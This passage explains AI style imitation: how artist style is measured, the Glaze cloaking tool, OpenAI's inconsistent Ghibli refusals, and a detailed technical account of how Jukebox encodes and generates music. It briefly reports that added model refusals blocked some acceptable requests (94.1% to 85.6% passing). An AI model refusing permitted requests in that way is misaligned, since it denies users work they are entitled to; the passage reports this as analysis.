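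This is partly circular, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret the name. CLIP might therefore match a picture to the right artist even if the picture didn't look like the artist's work. Casper and colleagues' other experiment didn't use names for matching. They compared one real picture by each artist with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist than to the rest. When they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, this was true for an average of 16 artists.

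That result is harder to dismiss, but it could still partly reflect subject matter, since an artist who always paints dragons will match a generated dragon. Somepalli and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity scores depend more on content than on style, so they trained the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD) as an alternative, using 511,921 images tagged with artists, movements and media. In a test on the WikiArt collection, the painting that CSD rated most similar was by the same artist 64.56% of the time, against 59.4% for CLIP and 25.9% for Gram matrices. They then scored Stable Diffusion 2.1's imitations of 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent, while one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence.

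Frochte showed that such thresholds can mislead. For each of 89 artists, he calculated the typical similarity between the artist's own works and subtracted the typical similarity to the works of the closest rival:

gap = similarity within the artist's works − similarity to the closest rival's works

For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, the gap is 0.449 − 0.534 = −0.085. By this measure his pictures resemble Sharaku's more than they resemble each other, so a high score for "Kyōsai" is little evidence of his style in particular. The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists, but only three of those results were statistically reliable because there were so few works per artist.

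He then asked four recent generators, Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2, for pictures in the style of eight of these artists. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 pictures in the styles of four artists with a clearly positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 in the styles of four with a negative gap. CSD also ranked the right artist first for only 2 of 24 genuine works by the second group, so the generators may not have been at fault. It matched most pictures in the style of Isaac Levitan to Ivan Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter.

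A perfect score does not always show that naming the artist affected the result. Goya ranked first for every picture generated with his name in the request, but all of his works in the collection were etchings. When Frochte removed the name and asked only for an etching of the same subject, Goya still ranked first for all 18 pictures. Frans Hals ranked first for 16 of 18 pictures with his name in the request and 10 of 18 without it, so naming him had some effect.

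These artists are all long dead, and Casper and colleagues tested living artists' styles only on a model from 2022. The best test so far of newer models on living artists involves the artists themselves. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), twelve contemporary artists from several countries supplied works for ChatGPT to imitate. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, repeated the exercise with a newer model, using five computer-vision models to compare the results and asking the artists for their views. They found that the newer imitations were more varied and closer to the originals in meaning. This shows progress in what the pictures depict, but is weaker evidence of whether the handling of paint or line got any closer.

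*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) used 1.95 million generated images to test whether software could tell which of 110 artists a prompt had named. Prompts that named several artists were the most difficult. Users often combine names, so an illustrator whose style is one of three in a picture may struggle to prove it.

### Cloaking pictures against imitation

Some artists have tried to make their pictures useless to anyone who downloads them to fine-tune a generator. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a free tool for this, also called Glaze, from the University of Chicago. It adds small changes, called a cloak, to a picture before the artist posts it.

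Glaze uses style transfer against the imitators. It first repaints the artist's picture in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for a faint change to the original that makes the original's features resemble those of the repainted version:

minimise ‖features(original + cloak) − features(repainted version)‖², with the visible change kept below a limit

A person still sees a charcoal portrait, but the generator's feature extractor represents it as closer to a Van Gogh. A model fine-tuned on enough such pictures learns the wrong style and produces it when a user asks for the artist's style.

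The developers surveyed more than 1,000 artists. They showed artists some of the imitations and counted a cloak as successful when the artists judged that the imitation had failed. The cloaks worked more than 92% of the time in ordinary conditions, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator took countermeasures. Asking artists was sensible, since the tool is meant for them. The second figure covers only the countermeasures the developers thought to try.

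In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools and concluded that none reliably protected artists, because an imitator could defeat them with widely available methods and little effort. Glaze's developers, who had already warned that a future method might overcome the tool, updated it in response. They present it as a way to make imitation harder while artists wait for legal protection.

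That defence works to some extent against casual imitators, who may move on to an uncloaked portfolio. It works less well against determined ones, because an artist can't update the cloak on a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Cloaking also doesn't help with older work. Rutkowski's pictures had been in Stable Diffusion's training data for months by the time Glaze appeared.

### Studio Ghibli and the limits of refusal

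A company that runs its own image generator can refuse requests for a living artist's style. OpenAI tried this in March 2025 but had problems within a day or two.

The new ChatGPT image model, released on 25 March, could restyle an uploaded photograph, and users found it very good at imitating the soft, pastel look of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. They converted selfies, family photographs and memes. Demand was so heavy that the system crashed, according to the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to one in the same style. On 28 March the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a Dominican woman in tears, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*.

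OpenAI had just announced that the model would refuse to imitate living artists. When asked about Ghibli, the company said that it "permits broader studio styles", which people had used for "inspired original fan creations" (Fortune, 2025). Studio Ghibli did not immediately comment. Users circulated Miyazaki's 2016 remark that he was "utterly disgusted", but he was talking about a demonstration of AI animation, not ChatGPT's pictures.

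OpenAI's distinction between living artists and studios has some justification. A studio's look is the work of many people and often outlasts any one of them, and banning every such look would rule out a good deal of ordinary fan art. But Ghibli is an especially poor example. Futurism's *Getting Animated* points out that Miyazaki pioneered the Ghibli look, directed most of the studio's best-known films, and is still alive. In effect, the policy protected his name more than his style, because it refused users who asked for Miyazaki but served those who asked for Ghibli and would have wanted nearly the same picture.

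The refusals were also inconsistent. The Decoder's article *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that some of its Ghibli requests produced pictures and others a copyright warning. The article suggests that the warnings came from the language model's own behavior rather than a deliberate rule. OpenAI's general test results make this plausible. In one set of adversarial tests, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the company's other filters, reduced the share of acceptable requests that got through from 94.1% to 85.6%.

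It is hard to tell how reliably current image generators refuse requests for a living artist's style. OpenAI had already announced the same refusal for its DALL-E 3 model in 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. It publishes failure rates for sexual, hateful, violent, political and other content, but lists no category for artists' styles, so outsiders can't tell how often a request for a living illustrator's style gets through.

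Dead artists get little protection of this kind. Frochte requested 192 pictures by name from the four generators in his test and had to discard only five, some because a model refused and others because the picture included a frame. A refusal also applies only to the service that makes it, so someone with a downloaded model and a LoRA of a living illustrator can still generate as many pictures as they like.

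## How Jukebox turned recorded music into codes

A CD-quality recording stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave, called samples, for every second of each channel, so four minutes of single-channel sound takes about 10.6 million numbers. A model that wrote a song sample by sample would have to look back about 2.6 million samples to repeat a melody from a minute earlier. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, handled about 1,000 steps at a time.

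Most researchers got around this by generating notes instead of sound.

### Why earlier systems wrote notes

The usual format for notes is MIDI, a digital score that lists which note each instrument plays, when, and how loudly. Roberts, Engel and colleagues (2018) collected about 1.5 million MIDI files for MusicVAE, the system described in *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music*. They divided each bar into 16 steps. At each step of a melody, the model output one of 130 options: 128 pitches, the end of a note, or a rest. A 16-bar melody lasts about 30 seconds and takes 256 steps, while a recording of the same length takes 1.3 million samples. In a blind comparison, listeners picked MusicVAE's 16-bar pieces as more musical about as often as they picked real ones.

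*MIDI-VAE* (Brunner, Konrad and colleagues, 2018) came closer to imitating a style. It compressed each bar into a code, in which a few numbers were trained to indicate the style. Swapping those numbers turned a classical piece into something more like jazz. The researchers trained separate classifiers to recognise the original style. On classical and jazz pieces left out of the model's training, the classifiers' average score for the original style fell from 0.87 to 0.39 after the swap. Most of the drop came from changing the instruments. The score fell from 0.90 to 0.20 for a classifier given only the instruments, and from 0.77 to 0.66 for one given only the pitches.

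OpenAI's *MuseNet* (2019) could write four-minute pieces for ten instruments, in styles from Mozart to the Beatles. It combined instrument, volume and pitch into one token, so "piano:v72:G1" meant that a piano starts a low G at volume 72. A user could ask for music in the style of the rock band Journey and get piano, bass, guitar and drums, but no singing.

Notes leave out most of what makes a singer recognisable. Frank Sinatra is one of the artists in MIDI-VAE's jazz collection, but the model received only pitches, volumes and instruments from his songs. Such a score can show that someone held an A for two beats, but not the vowel, the breath before the note, the vibrato or the timbre. For the birthday song, a note-based system could have written a tune that Taylor Swift might sing, but it could not have produced her voice or even the words. To imitate a voice, Jukebox had to work with recorded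 sound, which it first had to compress into much shorter sequences.

### The ordinary variational autoencoder

MusicVAE and MIDI-VAE are both variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A plain autoencoder isn't much use for writing new melodies. Its decoder, the half that rebuilds the data, may produce nonsense from a random code because training never covered that code.

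A VAE makes random codes usable. For each number in the code, the encoder (the half that compresses) gives a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The program then draws the number at random:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing the draw this way lets training adjust μ and σ, since the randomness is all in ε.

Ideally, training would maximise p(x), the probability that the model gives to a real example x. That is usually too hard to calculate, so training maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

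log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild x accurately from its code. E means the average over random draws of z. The second term, the KL divergence, is a penalty that measures how much the encoder's distribution of codes for this example, q(z | x), differs from a standard distribution, p(z). This standard distribution is usually the same bell curve as the noise. If σ is 1, the penalty is ½ × 2² = 2 when μ is 2, and zero when μ is 0. The penalty keeps the codes close to the standard distribution, so a random draw from that distribution is likely to decode into something sensible.

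The two terms conflict, because a code that holds a lot of information about a particular melody has to differ from the standard distribution. If the decoder is good at predicting each note from the previous ones, training can eliminate the penalty by removing all information about the melody from the code, a failure called posterior collapse. Roberts and colleagues saw signs of it in 16-bar melodies, where a simple decoder got only 62.0% of the steps right. A decoder that had to rely on the code for anything beyond the current bar got 81.2% right.

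### Picking codes from a fixed list

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the VQ-VAE, the kind of autoencoder that Jukebox uses. It replaces the random draw with a lookup. The encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the program finds the closest vector in a codebook. It stores only that entry's position in the codebook. To rebuild the sound, the decoder receives the codebook's vectors in the stored order.

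Suppose the codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances to the entries are 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53. The first entry is the closest, so the program stores the number 1. The decoder receives (1, 0), and the difference between that and (0.8, 0.3) is lost.

The encoder, codebook and decoder all start out untrained. Training improves them together by reducing three losses:

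total loss = reconstruction loss + codebook loss + β × commitment loss

reconstruction loss = (1/T) Σ (xₜ − x̂ₜ)²

codebook loss = (1/S) Σ ‖sg[hₛ] − eₛ‖²

commitment loss = (1/S) Σ ‖hₛ − sg[eₛ]‖²

Here x is the original sound, x̂ is the rebuilt sound, and T is the number of samples. S is the number of codes, h is the encoder's vector, and e is the codebook entry closest to it.

The codebook and commitment losses always have the same value, 0.13 in the example, but they change different things. The program treats whatever is in the brackets after sg, short for stop-gradient, as a constant when it works out corrections. The codebook loss holds the encoder's vector still and moves the entry (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3). The commitment loss holds the entry still and moves the encoder's output towards (1, 0). Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing too fast for the codebook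 entries to catch up. The weight β sets the strength of the commitment loss. Van den Oord and colleagues used 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well, while OpenAI used 0.02 for Jukebox.

The lookup causes a problem for the reconstruction loss, because training depends on knowing how a slight change in the encoder's output would affect the rebuilt sound. If the output moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3), the closest entry is still (1, 0), so the sound doesn't change and the program has no basis for correcting the encoder. The program therefore ignores the lookup when calculating corrections. It works out how (1, 0) should change to improve the sound, then applies that correction to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this shortcut, called straight-through estimation, gives biased corrections but works anyway.

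Jukebox replaces the codebook loss with a faster method that has the same aim. It sets each codebook entry to a running average of the encoder vectors matched to it. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the entry should end up at the centre of those vectors.

### What "variational" still means

Little of the original VAE remains. The encoder gives the closest entry a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so it no longer produces a range of possible codes. During training, the standard distribution treats every entry as equally likely, so with K entries the KL divergence is always log K. For Jukebox's 2,048 entries, that is 11 bits per code. Because the term is constant, it doesn't affect training and drops out, and *Generative Models* calls the variational framework "degenerate" in this case.

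An advantage of the fixed penalty is that training cannot reduce it by removing information from the code, as it can in an ordinary VAE. Van den Oord and colleagues reported that their model avoided this problem, known as posterior collapse, even with a powerful decoder.

The drawback is that random codes no longer produce sensible output. Real music uses some sequences of codes far more than others, so a string of entries picked with equal probability would probably decode to noise. Jukebox therefore needs a second model, the prior, which is trained to learn which sequences are likely and then generates new ones.

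In an early experiment with speech, van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings of 109 people, using one code for every 64 audio samples and giving the decoder each speaker's identity. The rebuilt speech had the same words but different intonation, which showed how much a code can leave out. When they gave the decoder another speaker's identity, it produced the same words in that person's voice, an early form of voice conversion. Losing the original intonation is tolerable in speech but not in a song, where changes in pitch form the melody.

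### Three versions of every song

Jukebox has three VQ-VAEs, which compress the same recording by different amounts. Each encoder is a stack of blocks, and each block halves the length of the sequence. The encoder for what OpenAI calls the top level has seven blocks, so it produces one code for every 128 samples (2⁷ = 128). The middle level has one code for every 32 samples, and the bottom level has one for every 8.

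Each level has its own codebook of 2,048 entries, so a code takes 11 bits to store (2¹¹ = 2,048). At the top level, each code covers 128 samples, so the 10,584,000 samples in a four-minute song become about 82,700 codes. That is 344.5 codes a second, or about 3.8 kbit/s. Uncompressed 16-bit mono sound at 44,100 samples a second takes 706 kbit/s, which is 186 times as much.

| | Samples per code | Sound per code | Codes in four minutes | Data rate |
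|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit mono sound | – | – | 10,584,000 samples | 706 kbit/s |
| Bottom level | 8 | 0.18 milliseconds | 1,323,000 | 60.6 kbit/s |
| Middle level | 32 | 0.73 milliseconds | 330,750 | 15.2 kbit/s |
| Top level | 128 | 2.9 milliseconds | About 82,700 | 3.8 kbit/s |

A code at the top level covers less than three thousandths of a second of sound, so it does not represent a note or a word. A sung syllable may take a hundred codes or more. However, the encoder uses about half a second of surrounding sound to select each code.

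The extreme compression lets Jukebox's prior use a longer stretch of music as context. That context holds 8,192 codes, which cover about 24 seconds of music at the top level but only 1.5 seconds at the bottom. The same number of raw samples would cover less than a fifth of a second. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) gives a more general reason to compress: most of the information in a sound or picture makes no difference to what people perceive, so a model that has to predict all of it wastes most of its capacity.

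The autoencoders had 2 million weights, compared with 5 billion in the prior. OpenAI trained the autoencoders on nine-second clips for three days, using 256 data-centre graphics cards.

### Keeping the whole codebook in use

A VQ-VAE can end up using only a few of its codebook entries, a failure called codebook collapse. An entry improves only when the program picks it, so one that starts far from all the encoder's outputs may never be picked. If only 16 of the 2,048 entries were in use, each code would carry at most 4 bits of information instead of 11.

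OpenAI dealt with this through random restarts. The program replaces any entry it uses too rarely with one of the encoder's current outputs, chosen at random. The new entry is close to some real music, so the program is likely to start using it.

### Getting the high frequencies back

When trained with only the reconstruction loss described above, Jukebox's autoencoders learned to rebuild just the low frequencies. One likely reason is that comparing sounds sample by sample penalizes errors that people can hardly hear. If the original is a steady high tone and the decoder produces the same tone half a cycle late, the two sound alike, but each peak in one lines up with a trough in the other. The average squared error is then four times what it would be if the decoder had left the tone out. High tones have short cycles, so even a tiny timing error can cause this mismatch, and training can reduce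 the loss by leaving those tones out.

OpenAI therefore added a spectral loss:

spectral loss = ‖ |STFT(x)| − |STFT(x̂)| ‖

The STFT, or short-time Fourier transform, cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and calculates which frequencies each window contains. The vertical bars keep the strength of each frequency and discard its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. The late tone would now have a loss close to zero, while leaving it out would produce a large loss.

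Long windows distinguish pitches well but blur the timing of a drum hit, and short windows do the opposite. Jukebox therefore adds up the losses for three window lengths, from about 5 to 27 milliseconds.

### Why one shared hierarchy failed

Training three unconnected autoencoders seems wasteful, because the bottom level has to re-encode everything in the top level. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* had used a single autoencoder with several levels for images, and OpenAI first tried the same for music. In principle, the top level would hold the broad shape of the music and the lower levels would fill in the detail.

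The bottom level learned to rebuild the sound almost perfectly early in training. That left almost nothing for the top level to contribute, and its codes sometimes collapsed completely. Adding losses that forced the model to use the top level distorted the final sound badly. Having the lower levels encode only what the higher ones had missed worked better, but OpenAI still found separate autoencoders cleaner and more effective. With separate autoencoders, each level has to rebuild the song by itself, so its codes have to contain as much of the music as they can.

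### How much each choice mattered

To measure these choices, OpenAI rebuilt 5,000 three-second clips that it had kept out of training. It reported the spectral convergence, which is the size of the error in the frequencies relative to the size of the original. On the usual decibel scale for such ratios, that is

20 × log₁₀(size of error / size of original)

At −20 decibels (dB), the error is a tenth the size of the original, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Silence would score 0 dB, because the error would be as large as the original. OpenAI does not give its formula, so the percentages below assume this scale.

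| Level and version | Spectral convergence | Error relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, as used in Jukebox | −23.0 dB | 7% |
| Bottom, no random restarts | −21.1 dB | 9% |
| Bottom, 256 codebook entries | −15.9 dB | 16% |
| Bottom, no quantisation | −40.5 dB | 0.9% |
| Middle, as used in Jukebox | −12.4 dB | 24% |
| Top, as used in Jukebox | −8.3 dB | 38% |
| Top, no spectral loss | −6.3 dB | 48% |
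| Top, single shared autoencoder | +2.9 dB | 140% |

The shared autoencoder did by far the worst. Its top level scored worse than silence, even though OpenAI trained it for twice as long as the others.

Random restarts mattered less, improving the bottom level by 1.9 dB and making no difference to the middle or top. OpenAI found that a model without them could sometimes catch up with more training, so the restarts mainly saved training time and protected against a bad start.

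The size of the codebook had a larger effect. Cutting it from 2,048 entries to 256 shortened each code from 11 bits to 8 but more than doubled the error. The error nearly vanished without quantisation, when the decoder received the encoder's exact vectors. But skipping quantisation also removes the compression, because each vector in Jukebox has 64 numbers and replaces only 8 samples at the bottom level.

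The 2 dB gain from the spectral loss deserves some caution, because spectral convergence measures almost the same thing that this loss trains the model to improve, and neither accounts for phase. In OpenAI's own listening, the loss brought back some high frequencies but also added distortion that sounded like scratchy noise.

### What a listener loses

The bottom level sounds best, and Jukebox uses it for its finished songs. OpenAI acknowledged that compressing and rebuilding the music still added audible noise, and suggested that better codes would reduce it.

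At higher levels, the sound becomes noisier and loses more of its high frequencies. A listener can still follow the melody and the singing at the top level, and OpenAI says the codes keep the essential information about pitch, timbre and volume. When trained without the spectral loss, the top level captured little above 2,000 Hz and sounded muddy. Much of the sound of cymbals, breath and consonants such as "s" lies above that frequency, so a singer would be harder to understand and probably harder to recognise.

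OpenAI compared its autoencoders with Opus, a widely used conventional audio format, at similar data rates. Opus also lost the higher frequencies, and it added noticeable faults at the lowest rate. OpenAI showed this with pictures of the frequencies but did not report a listening test, so the comparison doesn't establish which one people would prefer.

### How later codecs improved on this

A codec is a program that compresses sound and rebuilds it. Most neural codecs since Jukebox use residual vector quantisation, which splits the encoding across several small codebooks. *Absorbing Discrete Diffusion for Speech Enhancement* (2026) calls this method the "current dominant approach".

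*SoundStream* (2021) explains the need for several codebooks with the example of a codec limited to 6,000 bits a second. If the codec produces 75 vectors a second, each vector gets 80 bits. A single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries to use all 80 bits, which is far too many to store. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each also provide 80 bits, because choosing an entry from each one takes 10 bits, but they need only 8,192 entries in total.

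The codebooks work in sequence. The first one gives a rough match, and each of the others encodes the residual, which is whatever the previous ones missed. Suppose the encoder produces the single number 7.4:

| Codebook | Number to match | Entries | Choice | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.4 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Second | 2.4 | −2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

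The decoder adds up the choices and gets 7.5. These nine entries can represent 27 different numbers. *HARP* (2026) says that the early codebooks capture the coarse structure and the later ones add finer detail. OpenAI had wanted its shared hierarchy to split the music in this way, but here all the codebooks work at the same speed, and the later ones encode only what the earlier ones left over.

SoundStream's example uses 600 codes per second of audio, while Jukebox's bottom level uses about 5,500. A model that generates music one code at a time therefore has far fewer codes to produce with SoundStream, though the two systems' sound quality may differ. SoundStream can also lower its data rate by leaving out the later codebooks, so one trained model can serve both fast and slow connections. *Shao* (2026) describes a recent music generator that uses residual codes of this kind.

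Researchers are still changing the method. In *SwitchCodec*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that using the same number of codebooks throughout is inefficient because some sounds are much simpler than others. Their codec selects codebooks to suit the sound. *WaveRVQ* (2026) calculates the leftovers from the sound itself by rebuilding the recording and subtracting the result from the original, then runs them through the codec again.

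The best neural codecs still lose high frequencies and generate replacements for them, according to Pétermann, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *HE-NAC*. The codecs learn to do this through adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt sound from real sound and the codec learns to produce sound that the second network classifies as real. The replacements are convincing but imprecise. Pétermann and colleagues' own codec handles separate frequency bands differently, and in listening tests it beat both a leading neural codec and the conventional format HE-AAC at the same data rate or lower. Generated detail may be good enough for someone imitating a singer, but some of the breath and sibilance could come from the codec rather than from the singer.

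## How Jukebox produced a song from an artist's name and lyrics

A Jukebox user supplied an artist's name, a genre, some lyrics and a length. Three models then generated codes for the song, and a decoder turned the codes into sound. The largest model, the top-level prior, had 5 billion weights and produced the most compressed codes, which carried the melody and the singing. The other two, called upsamplers, had 1 billion weights each and added detail.

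### From coarse codes to fine ones

Every song in Jukebox exists as three sequences of codes, one for each level of compression. OpenAI split the probability of a song accordingly:

p(top, middle, bottom) = p(top) × p(middle | top) × p(bottom | middle, top)

This split follows the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, so it loses nothing in principle, and it lets a separate model learn each part. The prior learns the first part, and the upsamplers learn which finer codes usually accompany the coarser ones.

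Each part then breaks down code by code:

p(top) = p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × …

Jukebox generates codes one at a time, a method called ancestral sampling. It completes the top level first, then the middle, then the bottom. For each of the lower two levels, a small network stretches the coarser codes to the finer time scale and adds the result to the input of the upsampler, the model that generates the finer codes.

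| Model | Weights | Codes per minute of music | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level prior | 5 billion | About 20,700 | About 24 seconds |
| Middle upsampler | 1 billion | About 82,700 | About 6 seconds |
| Bottom upsampler | 1 billion | About 330,800 | About 1.5 seconds |

One minute of music takes about 434,000 choices, each from 2,048 codes and each requiring a run through a 72-layer network. The bottom upsampler has a context of only a second and a half, which is too short for composing a tune, but the codes from the levels above it already contain the tune.

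All three models are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers, in which each code draws on earlier ones. Comparing every pair in the 8,192-code context would take more than 33 million comparisons per layer. OpenAI reduced this by arranging the codes in a grid of 128 rows and 64 columns. Some layers let a code draw only on earlier codes in its own row, some only on those above it in its column, and some only on the previous row. Each code requires at most 128 comparisons per layer, but information from any earlier code can reach it in two steps.

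### What an artist's name controls

The models learned an embedding, a list of numbers, for each artist and each genre. The program added the artist's list to the genre's and placed the sum at the start of the sequence, so that it could influence every later code.

An artist's embedding combined voice and manner because nothing in the training separated them, so a user could not ask for Frank Sinatra's phrasing in somebody else's voice. The recordings were finished mixes of singer, backing vocals and band, and each mix was labelled as a whole with the artist's name. Anything that helped to predict the codes of a Sinatra recording could end up in his embedding, including his timbre, his phrasing, the brass section and perhaps the sound of 1950s recording equipment.

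The models also received the song's total length, the starting time of the current segment, and the fraction of the song that had passed. From this, Jukebox learned that spoken introductions come at the beginning and applause at the end. OpenAI heard generated songs open with slow instrumental warm-ups and fade out near the end.

### How Jukebox learned to sing words

OpenAI's early models were not given lyrics. A prior with 1 billion weights was too small to produce any singing. One with 5 billion produced singing, often with a compelling melody, but OpenAI describes most of it as babbling.

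Adding lyrics was difficult because the training data had each song's full lyrics but not the timing of each word. The text might also have "chorus" in place of the repeated words, or come from a different version of the song. OpenAI at first assumed that singers move through lyrics at a constant speed. Suppose a three-minute song has 1,800 characters of lyrics, or 10 a second. A 24-second stretch starting at one minute would then cover characters 600 to 840. The model's 512-character lyric window, centred on that stretch, would cover characters 464 to 976, which leaves some room for error.

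This crude method worked surprisingly well, according to OpenAI, but it failed for hip-hop and other fast lyrics. OpenAI therefore used the programs Spleeter, to extract the vocals from each song, and NUS AutoLyricsAlign, to work out when the singer sang each word, so that the window could match the timing of the singing.

A second transformer, the lyrics encoder, turns the characters in the window into features. Seven extra attention layers in the prior use queries from the music to find the matching characters. Nobody marked which character went with which code, but the model learned to match them because the next syllable helps predict the next sound. When OpenAI plotted the attention of one of these layers, it moved through the lyrics in order as the song progressed.

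OpenAI didn't want to retrain the 5-billion-weight prior from scratch, so it added the new layers to the finished model and set their output weights to zero. The model therefore worked exactly as before at first, and training then increased the layers' contribution wherever the lyrics helped. OpenAI also limited this stage to songs mainly in English, and the singing became intelligible.

### Songs longer than 24 seconds

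Most songs are much longer than the prior's context, so Jukebox uses windowed sampling. Once the context is full, the program keeps only the most recent half, which is 12 seconds, and generates 12 more. It repeats this until the song reaches the requested length. A smaller step would keep more of the earlier music in the context and improve the quality, but it would take longer.

A user can also supply the opening of a song, taken from a famous record or a recording of their own guitar playing. This is called primed sampling. The autoencoders turn the opening into codes, and the models continue from these codes as they would from their own.

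### What OpenAI's researchers heard

OpenAI judged the songs by ear. It argued that average listener ratings would not mean much, because everyone experiences music differently. That is a reasonable objection to rating a song's quality, but OpenAI could still have played the songs to strangers and asked them to name the singer. Without a test of that kind, there is no measure of how often Jukebox got a voice right, and the findings below are the impressions of the people who built it.

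In the most legally sensitive test, the researchers gave Jukebox artists' names with lyrics those artists had recorded, all from the training data. They found that none of the new versions was "noticeably similar to the original songs," though a bass line, a drum part or a few intervals of the melody occasionally echoed the original. They don't report how many versions they checked, and they don't describe an automatic search of the training recordings. Such a search might have caught memorisation that a few listeners would miss, such as a passage from another song by the same artist.

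The results were less clear-cut when the researchers supplied the first 12 seconds of a real song. The continuation was more likely to imitate the original tune and rhythm if the opening included singing, so the risk of copying depended partly on what the user supplied. Some continuations stayed close to the original at first, and all had moved on to new material after about 30 seconds, though that is long enough to contain a chorus. In Weights & Biases' *Experiments With OpenAI Jukebox*, a user of the released model also supplied existing recordings as openings and found that it did not produce completely new audio, possibly because the openings were too long.

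The researchers then tried to separate artists from their usual genres, mostly without success. Changing the genre for Sinatra or the blues guitarist Joe Bonamassa made a modest difference to the instruments, energy and atmosphere. The country singer Alan Jackson still sounded country even when they asked for hip-hop or punk. OpenAI attributes this to the artist's embedding overpowering the other information. The training data would encourage this, since a model trained on Jackson singing only country has no examples of him in other genres.

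Blending two artists means taking a weighted average of their embeddings:

blend = (1 − t) × Sinatra + t × Jackson

If Sinatra's list began (2, 0) and Jackson's (0, 4), setting t to 0.5 would give (1, 2). The result doesn't necessarily sound halfway between the two singers, though, and one blend of Sinatra and Jackson still sounded like Sinatra. Most blends produced a distinct, only vaguely recognisable voice. Halving every number in Céline Dion's embedding changed her timbre slightly but kept her vibrato. The researchers also made duets by switching embeddings during a song. Switching worked best during an instrumental break, because otherwise one voice could turn into the other mid-word.

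New lyrics gave better results. Jukebox could sing poems, verses generated by GPT-2, and technical terms from machine learning. It often put its highest or longest notes on the words that a human singer would have stressed. The singing improved when the lyrics resembled the artist's own in length and rhyme. Difficult words came out better when the researchers spelled them as they sound, so a user might have typed "Shivawn" for the name Siobhan.

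Jukebox could also continue music unlike anything the chosen artist had recorded. OpenAI's musicians recorded short ideas, including a progressive jazz passage with five beats to the bar, and the model kept that rhythm and fitted rapping to it. The user had to be able to play an instrument to do this.

### Where the songs fell short

Jukebox's songs don't have repeating choruses. In a pop song, the second chorus might start a minute after the first. By then the first chorus is outside the prior's 24-second context, so the prior can't repeat its tune. The lyrics can repeat, but the model generates a new melody for them. OpenAI also found that the melodies lacked the question-and-answer pattern of many human melodies and were generally less interesting than those people write. This is a serious weakness in a birthday song, because people will want to sing along.

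Besides the noise from compression, training mostly on Western music with English lyrics limited what the model could imitate.

The biggest practical obstacle was the wait. Generating the top-level codes for one minute of music took about an hour, and the upsamplers took another eight. A three-minute song would take 27 hours, and a user who disliked the result would have to start again. Jukebox was slow because it had to generate each code before it could start the next. OpenAI suggested training a faster model to reproduce Jukebox's output many codes at a time, and later song services were much faster.

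Because the model was slow, OpenAI also proposed running the upsamplers only on the user's final choice. The prior would generate several short continuations, and the user would listen to rough versions decoded straight from the top level, choose one and ask for more. This would save hours, but the user would have to judge from muffled recordings which version was worth keeping.

OpenAI shared Jukebox with ten musicians from various genres before releasing it. OpenAI acknowledged that the musicians did not find it immediately useful for their own work because of its limitations.

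### Who did the work

Jukebox asked little of its users because OpenAI had already done so much. The paper gives the number of graphics cards and the time for each stage of training:

| Stage | Cards × days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 256 × 3 | 768 |
| Upsamplers | 128 × 14 | 1,792, or 3,584 if each took this long |
| Top-level prior | 512 × 28 | 14,336 |
| Adding lyrics | 512 × 14 | 7,168 |
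| Total | | 24,064 or 25,856 |

A GPU-day is one graphics card working for one day. A single card would have needed 66 to 71 years for this training, not counting the earlier models that OpenAI built and replaced. If one such card could generate a minute of music in nine hours, the same amount of computing could have produced more than 21,000 three-minute songs.

Jukebox's users did not have to write, arrange, play, sing or record a melody. The musical skill came from the artists' recordings, while OpenAI's researchers had to collect and label the songs, match the words to the singing and design the models.

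Jukebox largely removed the need for musical training, but users still needed enough technical skill to run OpenAI's code. A programmer who couldn't sing might therefore have found it easier to use than a singer with no computing experience.

### The songs behind the model

OpenAI collected 1.2 million songs, half of them in English, and paired the songs with lyrics and other information from the website LyricWiki. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions permission from the artists or their labels. OpenAI said only that it was researching intellectual property rights and talking to people who worked in music.

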